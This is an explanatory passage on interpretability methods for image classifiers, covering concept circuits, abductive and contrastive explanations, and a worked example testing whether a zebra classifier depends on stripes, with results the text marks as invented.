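Most of these tests start with a person's suspicion, but Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to find spurious cues without one. They trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder that also learns how features in earlier layers influence features in later ones. This produces a map of connected concepts, which they call a concept circuit.

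The researchers first checked that the strongest connections mattered by replacing the ten most influential concepts for a class with their average activations. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this reduced the accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 70% to 44%. Replacing ten random concepts reduced it only to 66%.

To find spurious cues, the software compares a concept's influence on the class with how often the concept appears in images of the class. It labels a concept spurious if it rarely appears but has a strong influence. This rule picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by having people inspect images. Concepts that appear often are labeled "causal" if their influence is strong and "non-discriminative" if it is weak.

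The label "causal" is misleading. If nearly every zebra photo shows savannah and the network relies on it, the rule would call savannah causal because it appears often and has a strong influence. Chen and colleagues combined images from three datasets to reduce this kind of bias, but zebras probably stand on grassland in all three. The rule could also mark a real but rarely visible part of an animal, such as a zebra's teeth, as spurious. The two published examples were already known, so they show that the method can find such cues but not how often it is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the concepts and that the map doesn't fully capture cause and effect.

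Another limitation of many tests is that they change one concept at a time. Suppose a network answers "zebra" whenever it detects either stripes or savannah. Removing stripes from an ordinary zebra photo changes nothing, and neither does removing savannah, so a tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for combinations instead. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the answer the same when the software erases all the others. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. For a photo that contains both cues, three simple networks would have these explanations:

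| The network answers "zebra" when it detects | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Stripes | Stripes |
| Stripes or savannah | Stripes; savannah | Stripes and savannah together |
| Stripes and savannah together | Stripes and savannah together | Stripes; savannah |

The concepts come from a list of 150 to 300 words, which CLIP translates into directions in the network's activations. In the published examples, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the network's prediction of "ship" for some images, and "forest" was enough for "deer".

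The search can produce far more explanations than a person could read. It found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image for satellite images of lakes that one network classified as pasture. But in most of the cases Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image.

Some of the explanations are hard to believe. One of the most common for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The network may really respond to something sausage-shaped, or the translation from CLIP may be poor. The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues introduce also leaves in place anything in the activations that the word list doesn't cover, so "harbour" may not have been "enough" without some cue missing from the list.

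Canizales and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to decide which words were relevant to each class. This saves time, but relevance depends on the network's purpose. For example, relying on water may help a network sort holiday photos of ships, but it could cause it to miss ships in dry dock. Automated methods can propose cues and measure their effects, but people still have to check what a concept represents and decide whether the network should use it.

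### A worked example

Suppose someone browses the zebra class, sees stripes in every photo and at the top of the concept list, and concludes that "the model knows zebras by their stripes". They need to make this more precise before testing it, because it could mean that stripes are enough for the network to answer "zebra", that the network needs stripes, or that it uses stripes instead of the background. They decide to test the claim that the network needs stripes, but not savannah, to call an animal a zebra.

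The tester next looks for pictures with stripes or savannah but not both, which would distinguish the two hypothetical zebra classifiers. They collect photos from outside the gallery, including some from other classes, and choose them without looking at the network's answers. They also prepare two sets of altered images. Before running the network, they write down what the claim predicts and what would refute it. The results in the last column are invented.

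| Test | The claim predicts | It is refuted by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new photos of zebras in zoos, snow and streets | At least 80 "zebra" answers | 60 or fewer | 90 |
| 100 new photos of plain-coated horses on savannah | At most 10 "zebra" answers | 30 or more | 4 |
| 100 savannah zebras pasted onto streets and snow, compared with the same zebras pasted onto other savannah photos | At most 10 fewer "zebra" answers | 30 or more fewer | 6 fewer |
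| 100 savannah zebras with their stripes painted out | At most 20 "zebra" answers | 50 or more | 68 |

The gaps between the second and third columns allow for chance, since a percentage based on 100 photos can easily be off by up to ten points in either direction. A result that falls in a gap is inconclusive, and more photos are needed.

The first three results support the claim, and a tester who stopped there would probably believe it. The fourth contradicts it, because the network still classified 68 of 100 animals without stripes as zebras.

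Before rejecting the claim, the tester should check that the edit worked. Someone who doesn't know the network's answers can look for leftover stripes in each picture. People may miss faint traces that the network can detect, so the tester could also check whether the network's feature for stripes, if it has one, is still active. Photos of real zebras covered in mud would be a further check that needs no editing. If the result had been low instead, the main worry would be that the editing had confused the network. The tester could check this by using the same editor to change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky, and seeing whether the network still recognised the zebras.

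If the edits pass these checks, the claim is false, because the network can recognise a zebra without stripes. It doesn't necessarily rely on savannah instead, since it rejected 96 of the 100 horses on savannah. It may be responding to something else that distinguishes zebras from horses, such as their upright manes. That would be a reasonable way to recognise a zebra, so the network might be working well even though the viewer was wrong about how it works.

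The tester got the mane hypothesis from these results, so they need new photos to test it. They could take another 100 zebra photos and make three versions of each: one without stripes, one without a mane, and one without either. If either stripes or a mane is enough for the network to answer "zebra", most of those answers should disappear only in the third version. If most of them remain in that version, the mane hypothesis is wrong too.
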